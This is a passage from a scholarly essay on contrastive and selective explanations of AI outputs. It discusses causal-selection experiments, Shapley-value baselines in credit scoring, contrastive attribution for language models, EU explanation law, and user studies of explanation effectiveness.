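| The black wire caused the short circuit | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The drug story rules out blame but not credit, and the doctor may seem responsible for the good result because they took a risk. The mean of 3.9 is also slightly below the middle of the scale, so participants on average did not agree that the doctor caused the recovery. The wire example is better evidence because nobody holds a wire accountable. Even the philosophers leaned towards denying that the black wire caused the short circuit, although the short circuit would not have happened without it.

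Responsibility probably explains part of the effect in cases where people break rules, but it is hard to see how it could explain the whole effect. It is still unclear whether norms affect what people believe about causes or only which causal statements they will accept. A participant could think that "the black wire caused the short circuit" is true but misleading, and rate it lower for that reason.

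### What listeners learn from the choice of a cause

Kirfel and colleagues studied what people infer when somebody else picks a cause. In their example, your flatmate Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she knows one subject well and the other badly, but not which is which. She then tells you that she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject, though she has not said so.

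In the first experiment, some participants watched clips of two billiard balls heading for a third. Each ball had to get through a barrier, one with a 20% chance and the other with an 80% chance. Knocking the third ball through a gate required both balls in one version and either ball in the other. Other participants watched an equivalent story about two office workers and a motion detector, in which a boss had told one of the workers to stay away. In every final clip, both balls got through or both workers came in, and participants chose which one better explained what happened.

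Across both stories, 89% chose the abnormal event when both events were necessary, but only 32% did when either would have been enough. Miller's criterion of abnormality therefore needs qualifying, because most people prefer to cite the normal cause when either cause is sufficient.

Participants then read an explanation chosen by a fictional observer, Ben, and judged whether the event he cited was normal or abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant certainly abnormal, the mean answer was 84.6 when both events were necessary and 41.4 when either was enough. The second figure is close to a guess, so listeners learned much more from the explanation in the first case.

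In the second experiment, participants knew which event was abnormal but not whether both were necessary. When Ben cited the abnormal event, they put the chance that both were necessary at 74 out of 100 on average, and when he cited the normal one, at 27. Kirfel and colleagues compared this with Bayes' rule, using the shares of participants who had chosen the abnormal cause themselves in this experiment (87% and 33%):

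$$P(\text{both necessary}\mid\text{abnormal cause cited})=\frac{0.87\times0.5}{0.87\times0.5+0.33\times0.5}=0.725$$

The match is close. The researchers excluded 27% of participants from the first experiment and 33% from the second, mostly because they had not understood the setup, so the results apply to listeners who were following carefully.

Kirfel and colleagues discuss the proposal that speakers have these preferences because a cited cause is a good place to intervene. We can measure how good a ball is for intervening by how much controlling it changes the chance that the third ball goes through the gate.

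| Setup | Controlling the unlikely ball | Controlling the likely ball | Participants citing the unlikely ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls necessary | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 93% |
| Either ball enough | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 27% |

In each setup, most participants cited the ball that would be better to control. This fits Hitchcock and Knobe's account of what causal judgements are for, and it involves no blame.

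The important result for Miller is that listeners treat the choice of a cause as information. If a program picked one cause at random, its users would tend to draw conclusions, many of them false, about what was unusual and what was necessary.

### The communication-first account

Harding and colleagues build a general theory of explanation on this idea. They object to Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, which Miller adapted. It requires an explanation to be minimal and to cite something new to the listener, and they argue that these are usually good practice but should not be required. If two flatmates have both been drinking your milk and you want to know whom to confront, an answer that names both is better than one that names only one. And someone who knows that a burnt house had a thatched roof, but not that thatch helps fires start, learns a lot from "because the roof was thatched",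 even though they already knew about the roof.

Their own account begins with a listener who has asked why something happened and is unsure which of several causal situations is real. Each situation is again a causal model $M$ with a context $u$, and the listener gives it a prior probability. The listener must also choose an action, and $R(a,M,u)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $(M,u)$. The theory has three steps.

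First, a literal listener, $L0$, hears a message $m$ of the form "because X" and rules out every situation in which X was not an actual cause:

$$P_{L0}(M,u\mid m)\propto \text{Prior}(M,u)\times\mathbf{1}[m\text{ is true in }(M,u)]$$

The last factor is 1 if the message is true in the situation and 0 if it is not.

Second, a speaker who knows the real situation works out how much reward the literal listener would get after each possible message, written $U_S$. The speaker prefers messages that lead to high rewards and cost little effort to produce and understand:

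$$P_S(m\mid M,u)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,[U_S(m,M,u)-\text{Cost}(m)]\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best message.

Third, a more sophisticated listener, $L$, considers why the speaker chose that message over the others:

$$P_L(M,u\mid m)\propto \text{Prior}(M,u)\times P_S(m\mid M,u)$$

The goodness of an explanation is the reward this listener can expect after hearing it, minus the reward the listener could have expected without it:

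$$\text{Goodness}(m,M,u)=\sum_a \pi_L(a\mid m)R(a,M,u)-\sum_a \pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)R(a,M,u)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the listener takes each action. An explanation with negative goodness is worse than none.

One of their examples shows how the steps work together. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the forgotten birthday is another. He can apologise for the lateness alone or for both. The right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong choice −1. He asks Alice, who has time to mention only one cause. In fact, Charlie is cross only about the lateness.

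"Because you were late" is true whether or not the birthday contributed, so a literal listener would still have to guess. But if the birthday had contributed, Alice would have done better to mention it. Bob realises this, concludes that the birthday played no part, and apologises only for being late, for a payoff of 1. Without an answer, he would have guessed, for an average payoff of 0. The explanation therefore has a goodness of 1, but it would fail Miller's condition CE4 because Bob already knew that he was late and that his lateness was a cause.

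Halpern and Pearl used a different measure, the probability that a statement is an explanation given that it is true. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, point out that a statement could get the highest possible score and still be very unlikely to be true.

Often the speaker does not know what the listener has to decide. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume the listener wants to be able to change the outcome. They imagine a game in which the listener picks one variable to control and scores according to how often controlling it would change the outcome. For the billiard balls, the scores are the 0.8 and 0.2 in the table above, so the theory predicts which ball people cite.

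### Woodward's use of contrast

Harding and colleagues agree with interventionists such as Woodward that an explanation helps people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. But they object that interventionists stress how useful this information is and then leave the user out of the theory. On their reading, Woodward lets context determine only the contrast, meaning which alternatives to the fact a why-question is about. Once the contrast is set, the quality of an explanation does not depend on the listener. Woodward compares explanations by properties of the causal relations they cite, such as whether a relation would still hold under other conditions.

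Harding and colleagues test this on an example that Woodward discusses. A short circuit caused a fire, and it was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused the fire" is normally a better explanation than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire". Woodward attributes this to the more stable link between short circuits and fires. Harding and colleagues reply that both phrases refer to the same event, so the causal relation is the same. They imagine a listener who knows which event people consider the most noteworthy but has never heard the term "short circuit". The second explanation is better for that listener, and no property of the causal relation could account for this.

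The same complaint applies to Miller's definition of a contrastive cause, but not to his whole account, which adds the listener's epistemic state and several criteria for choosing among causes. The communication-first account supports both additions and provides a way to weigh the criteria against one another, which his account lacked. It goes further by including what the listener needs to do as well as what the listener does not know. The physician in Hanson's road accident would normally cite haemorrhage, but if she had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help the court.

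However, the measure gives no result until somebody specifies the possible actions and their rewards, and Harding and colleagues admit that their examples are simplified. Their formal model also allows only one foil, that the fact did not happen. An entomologist who asks why the answer is "Bee" rather than "Fly" would have to rephrase the question as a decision, such as how to change the picture to get "Fly".

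The account also fits Miller's two steps better than it first appears to. Harding and colleagues assume an egalitarian definition of an actual cause and attribute all selection among causes to communication. If they are right, the effects of norms that Hitchcock and Knobe found in causal judgements may belong to Miller's second step.

### When the explainer knows the whole causal model

A person looking at a burnt house has to infer what caused the fire, and expectations about what is normal may affect that inference from the start. An explainer with the full causal model of a program can instead calculate the output for any change to any variable, and the results do not depend on who is asking. None of these views conflicts with that. Hitchcock and Knobe do not rank some causes above others when describing causal structure, and Schaffer's four-term claims are true or false regardless of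 context once someone has specified the alternatives to the cause and the effect.

The first step in judging causes does not depend on the audience, but it produces only a record of what depends on what. To get from that record to a list of "the causes", someone has to choose the variables, such as whether to describe an image by the animal's legs or by its pixels, and the alternatives. Miller's rule that any alternative will do is one such choice of alternatives, and setting the baseline for a feature attribution is another. Miller defines causal attribution as extracting "the causes, or the main causes", and identifying the main causes takes still more, because for Mill and Lewis a cause is the main one only relative to somebody's interests.

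The functions in a program do not determine what is normal either. The table of arthropods does not show whether most of the entomologists' pictures are of beetles, or whether a picture of a spider was supposed to be in the batch. Hitchcock and Halpern, among other philosophers, have proposed adding a distinction between default and deviant states to causal models, but Schaffer and Thomas Blanchard have criticised this proposal. Choosing causes by abnormality requires knowing what is normal, and for a program that information has to come from data about its inputs or from the people who use it.

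Miller was therefore wrong to describe causal attribution as a task that a program could complete before anyone asked a question. Correcting this supports his main conclusion, since even the list of causes he thought insufficient depends on choices that the user may not share.

An explanation could still help a user who also had the full model and could work out the best thing to change for themselves. Kirfel and colleagues consider why this might be so for their own participants, who knew nearly everything about the setup. They answer that the calculation may take the listener too much effort, and a speaker who has already done it can pass on the result. This spares the listener little effort with two billiard balls, but it would spare a great deal for someone holding the weights of a neural network.

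## What the argument asks of an explanation of an AI output

To explain an output in Miller's sense, a program has to do more than find causes. It also has to determine which foil the user has in mind, cite only what differs between the fact and the foil, leave out what the user already knows, and let the user ask follow-up questions. Miller admits that not every application can do all of this.

### Settling the foil

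The simplest way to learn the foil is to ask the user for it. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, accepted questions such as "Why didn't you do X?", which state the foil. The arthropod classifier could list the other labels for the user to click on. But asking takes the user's time, and Miller expects it to be impractical in some applications. The program would then have to infer the foil, perhaps from the user's gestures or gaze. Lipton held that a contrastive question makes sense only when the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, so the program could also favor alternatives that resemble what happened over remote ones.

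If nothing indicates which alternative the questioner has in mind, the program needs a default. Miller suggests using a normal case. The more obvious default, "rather than not P", excludes none of the causes. Suppose a program that assesses the risk of glaucoma, an eye disease, gives a patient a positive diagnosis, and the patient asks why. The program could pick one or more typical people without the diagnosis, whose symptoms are closer to those of the general population, and explain how the patient differs from them.

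Using a typical healthy person as the default foil shortens the answer, because it leaves out anything the patient shares with that person. But the designer decides who is typical on the user's behalf, and the user may never find out. If the program compares an 80-year-old patient with a typical healthy person of 45, the explanation will probably mention age, but it won't if the comparison is with healthy 80-year-olds.

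### What the user knows and what the user can ask next

A program has to keep some record of what users know if it is to leave that out. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, a system from the early 1990s that taught people complex principles through dialogue, stored the user's knowledge and level of expertise. It updated this record by asking questions like "Do you know X?" and by noting when the user asked for clarification. Cawsey tried it on only a few people and did not formally evaluate it.

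A refused loan applicant already knows their income and how many payments they missed, so if a program left out every fact the applicant knew, its explanation would be empty. It should leave out only the facts that the applicant already knows affected the decision.

A short answer is less risky when the user can ask further questions. A program that guesses the wrong foil will give a useless answer, but the user can then say what they wanted to know. The philosopher Douglas Walton worked out rules for such dialogues. In one of his proposals, the explainer asks new questions to check that the listener has understood, since someone can repeat an explanation without understanding it. Another rule lets the dialogue end for practical reasons, so that requests for more explanation don't continue indefinitely. Miller also warns against explaining every decision unprompted, because the explanations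 become a distraction as users learn how a system behaves.

### How Shapley values divide up a difference

The most popular feature attribution methods contain a contrast, even though feature attribution seems to have no place for a foil. They use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

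Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a version that uses one baseline. Take the input $x$ that needs explaining and a second input $r$, the baseline. Start from the baseline and replace its values with those of $x$, one feature at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. Repeat this for every possible order of the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when its turn comes. For $M$ features,

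$$\phi_i(x,r)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(z_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(z_S)\big]$$

where $z_S$ is the input with the values of $x$ for the features in $S$ and the values of $r$ for the rest.

Whatever the order, the steps lead from $f(r)$ to $f(x)$, so the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i\phi_i(x,r)=f(x)-f(r)$$

The baseline acts as a contrast, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. This is close to what Lipton's Difference Condition requires.

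We can apply this to the bee, using a fly as the baseline and an output of 1 for "Bee" and 0 for anything else. The output changes to 1 only when the fly has both a stinger and four wings. Whichever of these is added second changes the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a score of 1/2, and the other three features get zero. The same two features make up the explanation under Miller's formal definition. With a spider as the baseline, all five features differ and each gets 1/5.

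### One refused applicant and two baselines

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{income}-3\times\text{missed payments}+\text{years employed}$$

and approves anyone with at least 8 points. (The units of income don't matter here.) An applicant with an income of 4, two missed payments and one year of employment scores 3, and the lender refuses the loan. For a formula like this, the Shapley value of each feature is just its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

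| | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution against the average | Approved friend | Contribution against the friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 6 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| Years employed | 1 | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score or total | 3 | 14 | −11 | 9 | −6 |

Both sets of contributions are correct for the same formula and the same applicant, but they are answers to different questions. Missed payments are the least important of the three features when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but the only one that matters when he or she is compared with the friend. In Miller's terms, the friend is a surrogate because the friend's approval really happened, and the question is "Why did you refuse me but approve my friend?"

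The choice also affects what the applicant would do next. Matching the average in income alone, or in years of employment alone, would bring the score to 7, which is still a refusal. Matching the average in missed payments would bring it only to 6, but matching the friend's record of no missed payments would bring it to 9. An applicant who saw only the comparison with the average might reasonably look for a better-paid job and be refused again.

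### Why two complete attributions fall short

Many programs answer "why not" questions, but Miller complains that most of them make no explicit use of the difference between the fact and the foil. A program can miss this difference by explaining each separately. Suppose a user asks why a program labelled a picture "Crow" instead of "Magpie", and the program highlights everything that fits a crow, then everything that fits a magpie. It highlights the beak, feathers, wings and feet both times. The user already knew that the animal was a bird, and still has to notice that a magpie has white colouring and this bird doesn't.

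Two complete lists, one for the bee and one for the fly, would contain ten entries in total. Six would be irrelevant, because the two animals share three features and each would appear in both lists. A program that gave both lists would leave the user to select the relevant entries, which was Miller's objection to a single complete list.

A program could make the comparison itself by subtracting one attribution from the other. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a system that does this with Shapley scores. For each feature, the system takes a transaction's score and subtracts the average score of several reference transactions. It treats the features with the largest differences as the ones that set the transaction apart.

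In the credit example, subtracting the friend's contributions from the refused applicant's gives the same result as using the friend as the baseline. Against the average applicant, the friend's contributions are −4 for income, 3 for missed payments and −4 for years employed, and the refused applicant's are −4, −3 and −4. The differences are 0, −6 and 0.

Subtracting one case's Shapley values from another's can give the wrong explanation when features interact. Suppose the score is income multiplied by years employed, and the baseline is zero for both. An applicant with an income of 4 and one year of employment scores 4, which the Shapley values split into 2 and 2. A friend with the same income and three years of employment scores 12, split into 6 and 6. Subtracting the friend's values from the applicant's gives −4 for each feature, which attributes half the gap to income, although the two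 earn the same. If we use the friend as the baseline instead, income correctly gets 0 and employment gets −8. The system in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* applies subtraction to XGBoost, which can capture interactions, so it could attribute a difference in scores to features that are the same in both transactions.

### Who chooses the baseline

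Shapley methods often average results over many baselines, typically a sample of the data. Merrick and Taly showed that several well-known methods differ only in which baselines they average over. They thought that the person receiving the explanation should choose the baselines, to answer a specific contrastive question. For example, when software gives a student's work a B+, comparing it with work that got an A− is more useful than comparing it with everybody's.

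They tried this on a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. It gave one high-income applicant a 0.28 chance of default, which was high enough for a refusal. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most to that prediction, both in a comparison with all applicants (0.10) and in one with accepted applicants only (0.11). Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 in the first comparison but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 in the second, so averaging over all applicants had hidden three of the reasons.

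Averages can also hide contributions that nearly cancel out. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day contributed an average of only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210. Yet it had the largest contribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its average was small because it raised the prediction against some baselines and lowered it against others.

One method that Merrick and Taly examined does not fit this pattern, and its scores are not even causal attributions. It is a version of SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, that fills in missing features according to how features occur together in the data. Merrick and Taly imagined a moving company with a model that recommends hiring every man and no women. In the company's data, everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a man who is good at lifting, the method gives sex and lifting the same score, although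 the model ignores lifting. These scores would badly mislead someone checking the model for discrimination.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues used Miller's survey to criticise the whole approach of explaining outputs with Shapley values. They read the usual scores as answers to "Why this output rather than the average output?", and doubted that anyone wants to know that. The average may be an output that no possible case would receive. For example, if a program outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves 30% of applicants, the average is 0.3, which no applicant gets or expects.

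A better baseline answers that objection, but Kumar and colleagues raised others. A Shapley value averages over every order in which the features could change, whereas people think some contrasts matter more than others. Kumar and colleagues cited Lipton's example of long-winged beetles, where he preferred the temperature to the mutation as an explanation. If the baseline is a beetle at another temperature with neither mutation, the temperature and the mutation each get 1/2. We can use the scores to identify which features made a difference, but we need further criteria to choose among them.

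People also can't learn from the scores how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where the average input and the average output are both 0. Someone with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, so the input has a score of 2. This person might think that a larger $x$ would raise the output further, but 2 is the highest possible output.

More recent work treats the baseline as part of the question. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that different sets of baselines define different Shapley values, so choosing among them is a modelling decision, not just a matter of more precise calculation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), compares eight ways to define the scores and describes one of them as a blend of attribution and contrast. That one takes its baselines only from cases with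 particular outputs, much as Merrick and Taly did with accepted applicants.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts from applicants whom a model classifies as bad risks, finds changes that would make them good risks, and divides the improvement among the changed features. Across 138 such applicants, an average of about 2.5 features changed. This answers the complaint about guidance fairly well, because all the changes together would produce the foil. But several different sets of changes would often get an applicant approved, and someone has to choose which set to explain.

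Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of comparison group matters. They compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, picked either at random or as the most similar to the declined applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the main reason for the refusal for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks built into the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

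The most striking case is an applicant who has one seriously overdue account and uses 53% of their available credit. The contributions are in log odds of default, so a positive number counts against the applicant.

| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit used | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
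| Contribution of credit use, balance and limit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap, including other features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

This applicant is not typical, because Sudjianto and Burakov selected the case for its large change. But the lender could truthfully give either reason. The official guidance on Regulation B, the US rule that governs the reasons lenders give for refusals, describes comparisons both with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. A lender can therefore affect which reason people hear without changing how it makes decisions.

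### Explaining one word rather than another

At each step, a language model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words) by how well each continues the text. An ordinary attribution for the chosen token mixes the reasons for its grammar, tense and meaning. Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed separating these reasons in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022).

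Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If we ask why it chose "are" rather than "is", the plural "keys" should get most of the credit. If we ask why it chose "are" rather than "were", it should get hardly any, because both words are plural. Yin and Neubig calculate scores for the difference between the two candidates. In one of their methods, the score of input word $i$ is

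$$c_i=x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}\big[q(a)-q(b)\big]$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the word, and $q(a)$ and $q(b)$ are the model's scores for the fact and the foil. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}$ measures how the difference would respond to a small change in $x_i$. Here subtracting two complete attributions gives exactly the same result, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

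The researchers tested their methods on grammatical choices for which linguists know the relevant word in the sentence, and the contrastive scores agreed with the linguists better than ordinary scores did. But the researchers supplied the foils themselves. A program that had to guess which word the user expected would have to choose from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, a much harder task than the arthropod classifier faces.

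### Attribution graphs

Scores for input words don't show what happens inside the model. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way to trace this in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model. Many of the substitute's internal units, which they call features, respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and they call the resulting network an attribution graph.

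In their best-known example, the model outputs "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another from the word "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

Calculating the links is causal attribution, at least for the substitute model, and selection comes afterwards. A program first removes the features that contribute least, so it selects by strength rather than by relevance to a question. The researchers then name each remaining feature after looking at what activates it, merge similar features into groups, and draw a diagram of the groups they consider important. So the simple story about Dallas is largely a product of people's choices. The California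 experiment is good evidence that the Texas group matters, but it doesn't rule out that something left out of the diagram matters too. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The graph also has a hidden baseline. The calculation starts from the score of the output word minus the average score of all the words in the vocabulary, so the graph explains why the model favoured "Austin" over the average word, which is as odd a foil as the average loan decision. More natural foils would each pick out a different part of the graph. The Texas features should explain why the model output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the capital features why it output "Austin" rather than "Houston".

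In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let other people build attribution graphs for open models and choose how to prune and group the features. The tools suit researchers investigating a model, who may want to follow several paths. But an attribution graph is the kind of causal chain that Miller thought lay users could not be expected to interpret.

### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a lender could not explain an automated decision by publishing its algorithm. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The Court had to interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in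 such decisions.

The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, would not be concise and intelligible enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court added that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

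The judgment is in line with Miller's practical conclusion, since a description of every step is about as complete as a causal attribution can be. But the Court's reason was that people would not understand such a description, and Lewis could also have accepted that reason. The judgment does not require the explainer to find out the customer's foil. The suggestion about changes in the data does assume a foil, namely a different result, but it does not specify which of the many possible changes to mention.

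Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including many credit decisions. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not define the main elements, so the lender can still choose the comparison that determines them. This right was originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the same definition of a high-risk system, so refused borrowers may not be able to use it before December 2027.

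## Whether contrastive and selective explanations help people using AI

The rules on automated decisions assume that a good explanation helps the person who gets it. Miller assumed this too, but most of his evidence came from people explaining things to other people. Someone using a program is often in a different position. A doctor, for example, may care more about whether a diagnosis is right than about why the program suggested it.

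Some researchers who test explanations of AI outputs ask people whether they like an explanation. Others check whether people can predict what the system will do, or whether they make better decisions. An explanation that does well on one measure often does badly on another.

### "Why" and "why not"

In an early study, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then tested how well the participants understood the system. Explanations of why the system did something improved both understanding and trust. Participants who learned why it had not done something else understood it less well than those who learned why it acted as it did, though they still performed adequately.

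Miller's survey would lead a reader to expect the opposite result. Miller could reply that a "why not" explanation need not compare the missing outcome with the actual one. The type of test may also have mattered, because predicting a system's behaviour in new cases requires knowing what generally produces each output, and an explanation that addresses a single foil leaves out most of that.

Later studies looked at counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews this work and finds mixed support for such explanations. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who saw contrastive rules said they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting what it would do,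 and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

*ACTER* (2024) reports another negative result. Participants without expertise watched a simulated car crash on a highway and read explanations of how different earlier actions could have changed the outcome. These explanations did not help them diagnose or correct the failures.

There are positive results too. In *For Better or Worse* (2023), 161 participants studied an automated system's predictions to learn how it worked. Some read how a change would have improved the outcome, and others how a change would have worsened it. Those who read about better outcomes performed best and knew more about the system afterwards. So the choice of foil can affect how much people learn, as we would expect from Miller's account.

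### What leaving things out costs

Miller wants explainers to give only a few causes. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested what happens when explanations leave things out. They built a music recommender that found artists by looking at listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs with a set of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each one.

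The researchers varied how truthfully the explanations described the system (soundness) and how much of the system they covered (completeness). The soundest explanations showed some of the actual decision trees, while the least sound ones used a much simpler substitute that cited one feature of the song. The most complete ones added a flow chart of the whole process and showed more of the similar listeners.

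In Kulesza and colleagues' study, three of the four highest scores for understanding came from people who had the soundest and most complete explanations, while people with medium explanations mostly scored low. The researchers had expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, because they thought the fullest explanations would overwhelm people. Participants with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the others.

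Sound but incomplete explanations worked badly. People who received the real decision trees but little else had some of the lowest scores. Those who received the one-feature explanations trusted them least, and one complained that loudness kept appearing on the sheet. People could make the same complaint about a program that selected one true cause each time, if that cause kept recurring.

Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. Participants were also scored on their knowledge of the whole recommender, including the process in the flow chart, which the medium group never saw. Miller's short answers are meant for someone asking about one output, and none of the four groups received an explanation selected to answer a particular question. The study is better evidence that short explanations are a poor way to teach people how a system works.

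Users might get the benefits of both summaries and detailed explanations if the details arrive gradually. In a 2026 study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people preferred summaries because they found them comfortable. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently help people criticise the data better than summaries did. When people could open the details step by step, they took in much more but reported about as much mental effort as people who read summaries. This gives some support to Miller's view that an explanation should work like a conversation.

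### Outputs that users did not expect

If the foil is usually what the user expected, a contrastive explanation should be most useful when an output is surprising. *That's (not) the output I expected!* (Riveiro and Thill, 2021) tested this with 181 participants, who saw how a program had classified texts. The explanations covered either why the program chose a category or why it chose that category instead of another.

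As Riveiro and Thill had predicted, the plain explanation was appropriate when the output matched what people expected. Neither the plain nor the contrastive explanations were appropriate when it did not, although the contrastive ones seemed to contain some of what people needed. In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill asked people which explanation they wanted, and most wanted none when the output matched their expectations.

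The follow-up fits Miller's claim that people mostly ask about surprises. But the first study suggests that identifying the foil is not enough. Someone who disagrees with a classifier may suspect it is wrong, and a list of differences between two categories does not show whether it is.

### Explaining the mistake a user is likely to make

The largest direct test of a contrastive explanation against an ordinary one concerns exercise advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For example, the AI suggests pilates for Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who likes indoor group activities and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

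An ordinary explanation, which the researchers call unilateral, listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the fact that people do it indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and it might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. This explanation left out the features that the two exercises shared.

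To find the foil, Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on the choices of people who had done the task without help. For each character, the model predicted the exercise people were most likely to choose other than the AI's. Two other groups also received contrastive explanations. For one group, the foil was a random exercise. People in the other group chose an exercise before they saw the AI's suggestion, and their choice became the foil.

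The analysis covered 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was correct about 71% of the time.

| Help received | Correct when working alone afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
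| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

The figures for working alone are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, although the difference is less than half a question out of five. They did not make better decisions while they had the AI's help (56% correct compared with 58%).

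None of the explanations protected people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it answered correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people answering the same kind of question without AI. Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too. The contrastive explanations therefore gave people two wrong answers to choose between.

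The group whose own choices became the foils is the most interesting for Miller's theory, because the program did not have to guess which alternative these people were considering. They did not learn significantly more than people given ordinary explanations, though the comparison is imperfect because members of this group who had already agreed with the AI also received ordinary explanations. They also felt less competent and less free to decide for themselves, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them.

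The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). So the experiment gives good evidence that this contrastive design taught people more than the ordinary one, but weaker evidence that the foil has to match what the user was thinking. People may have benefited just from learning what many others would wrongly choose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested what people learned about exercise, but not whether anyone understood the AI better. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so a questionnaire about competence would not have revealed the main result.

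### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an output in fluent prose, which people tend to like. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighted words with explanations written by a language model in a system for spotting fake reviews. Participants rated the written explanations higher on all six scales, with some of the largest differences in satisfaction and ease of understanding. These ratings do not measure whether participants got better at spotting fake reviews.

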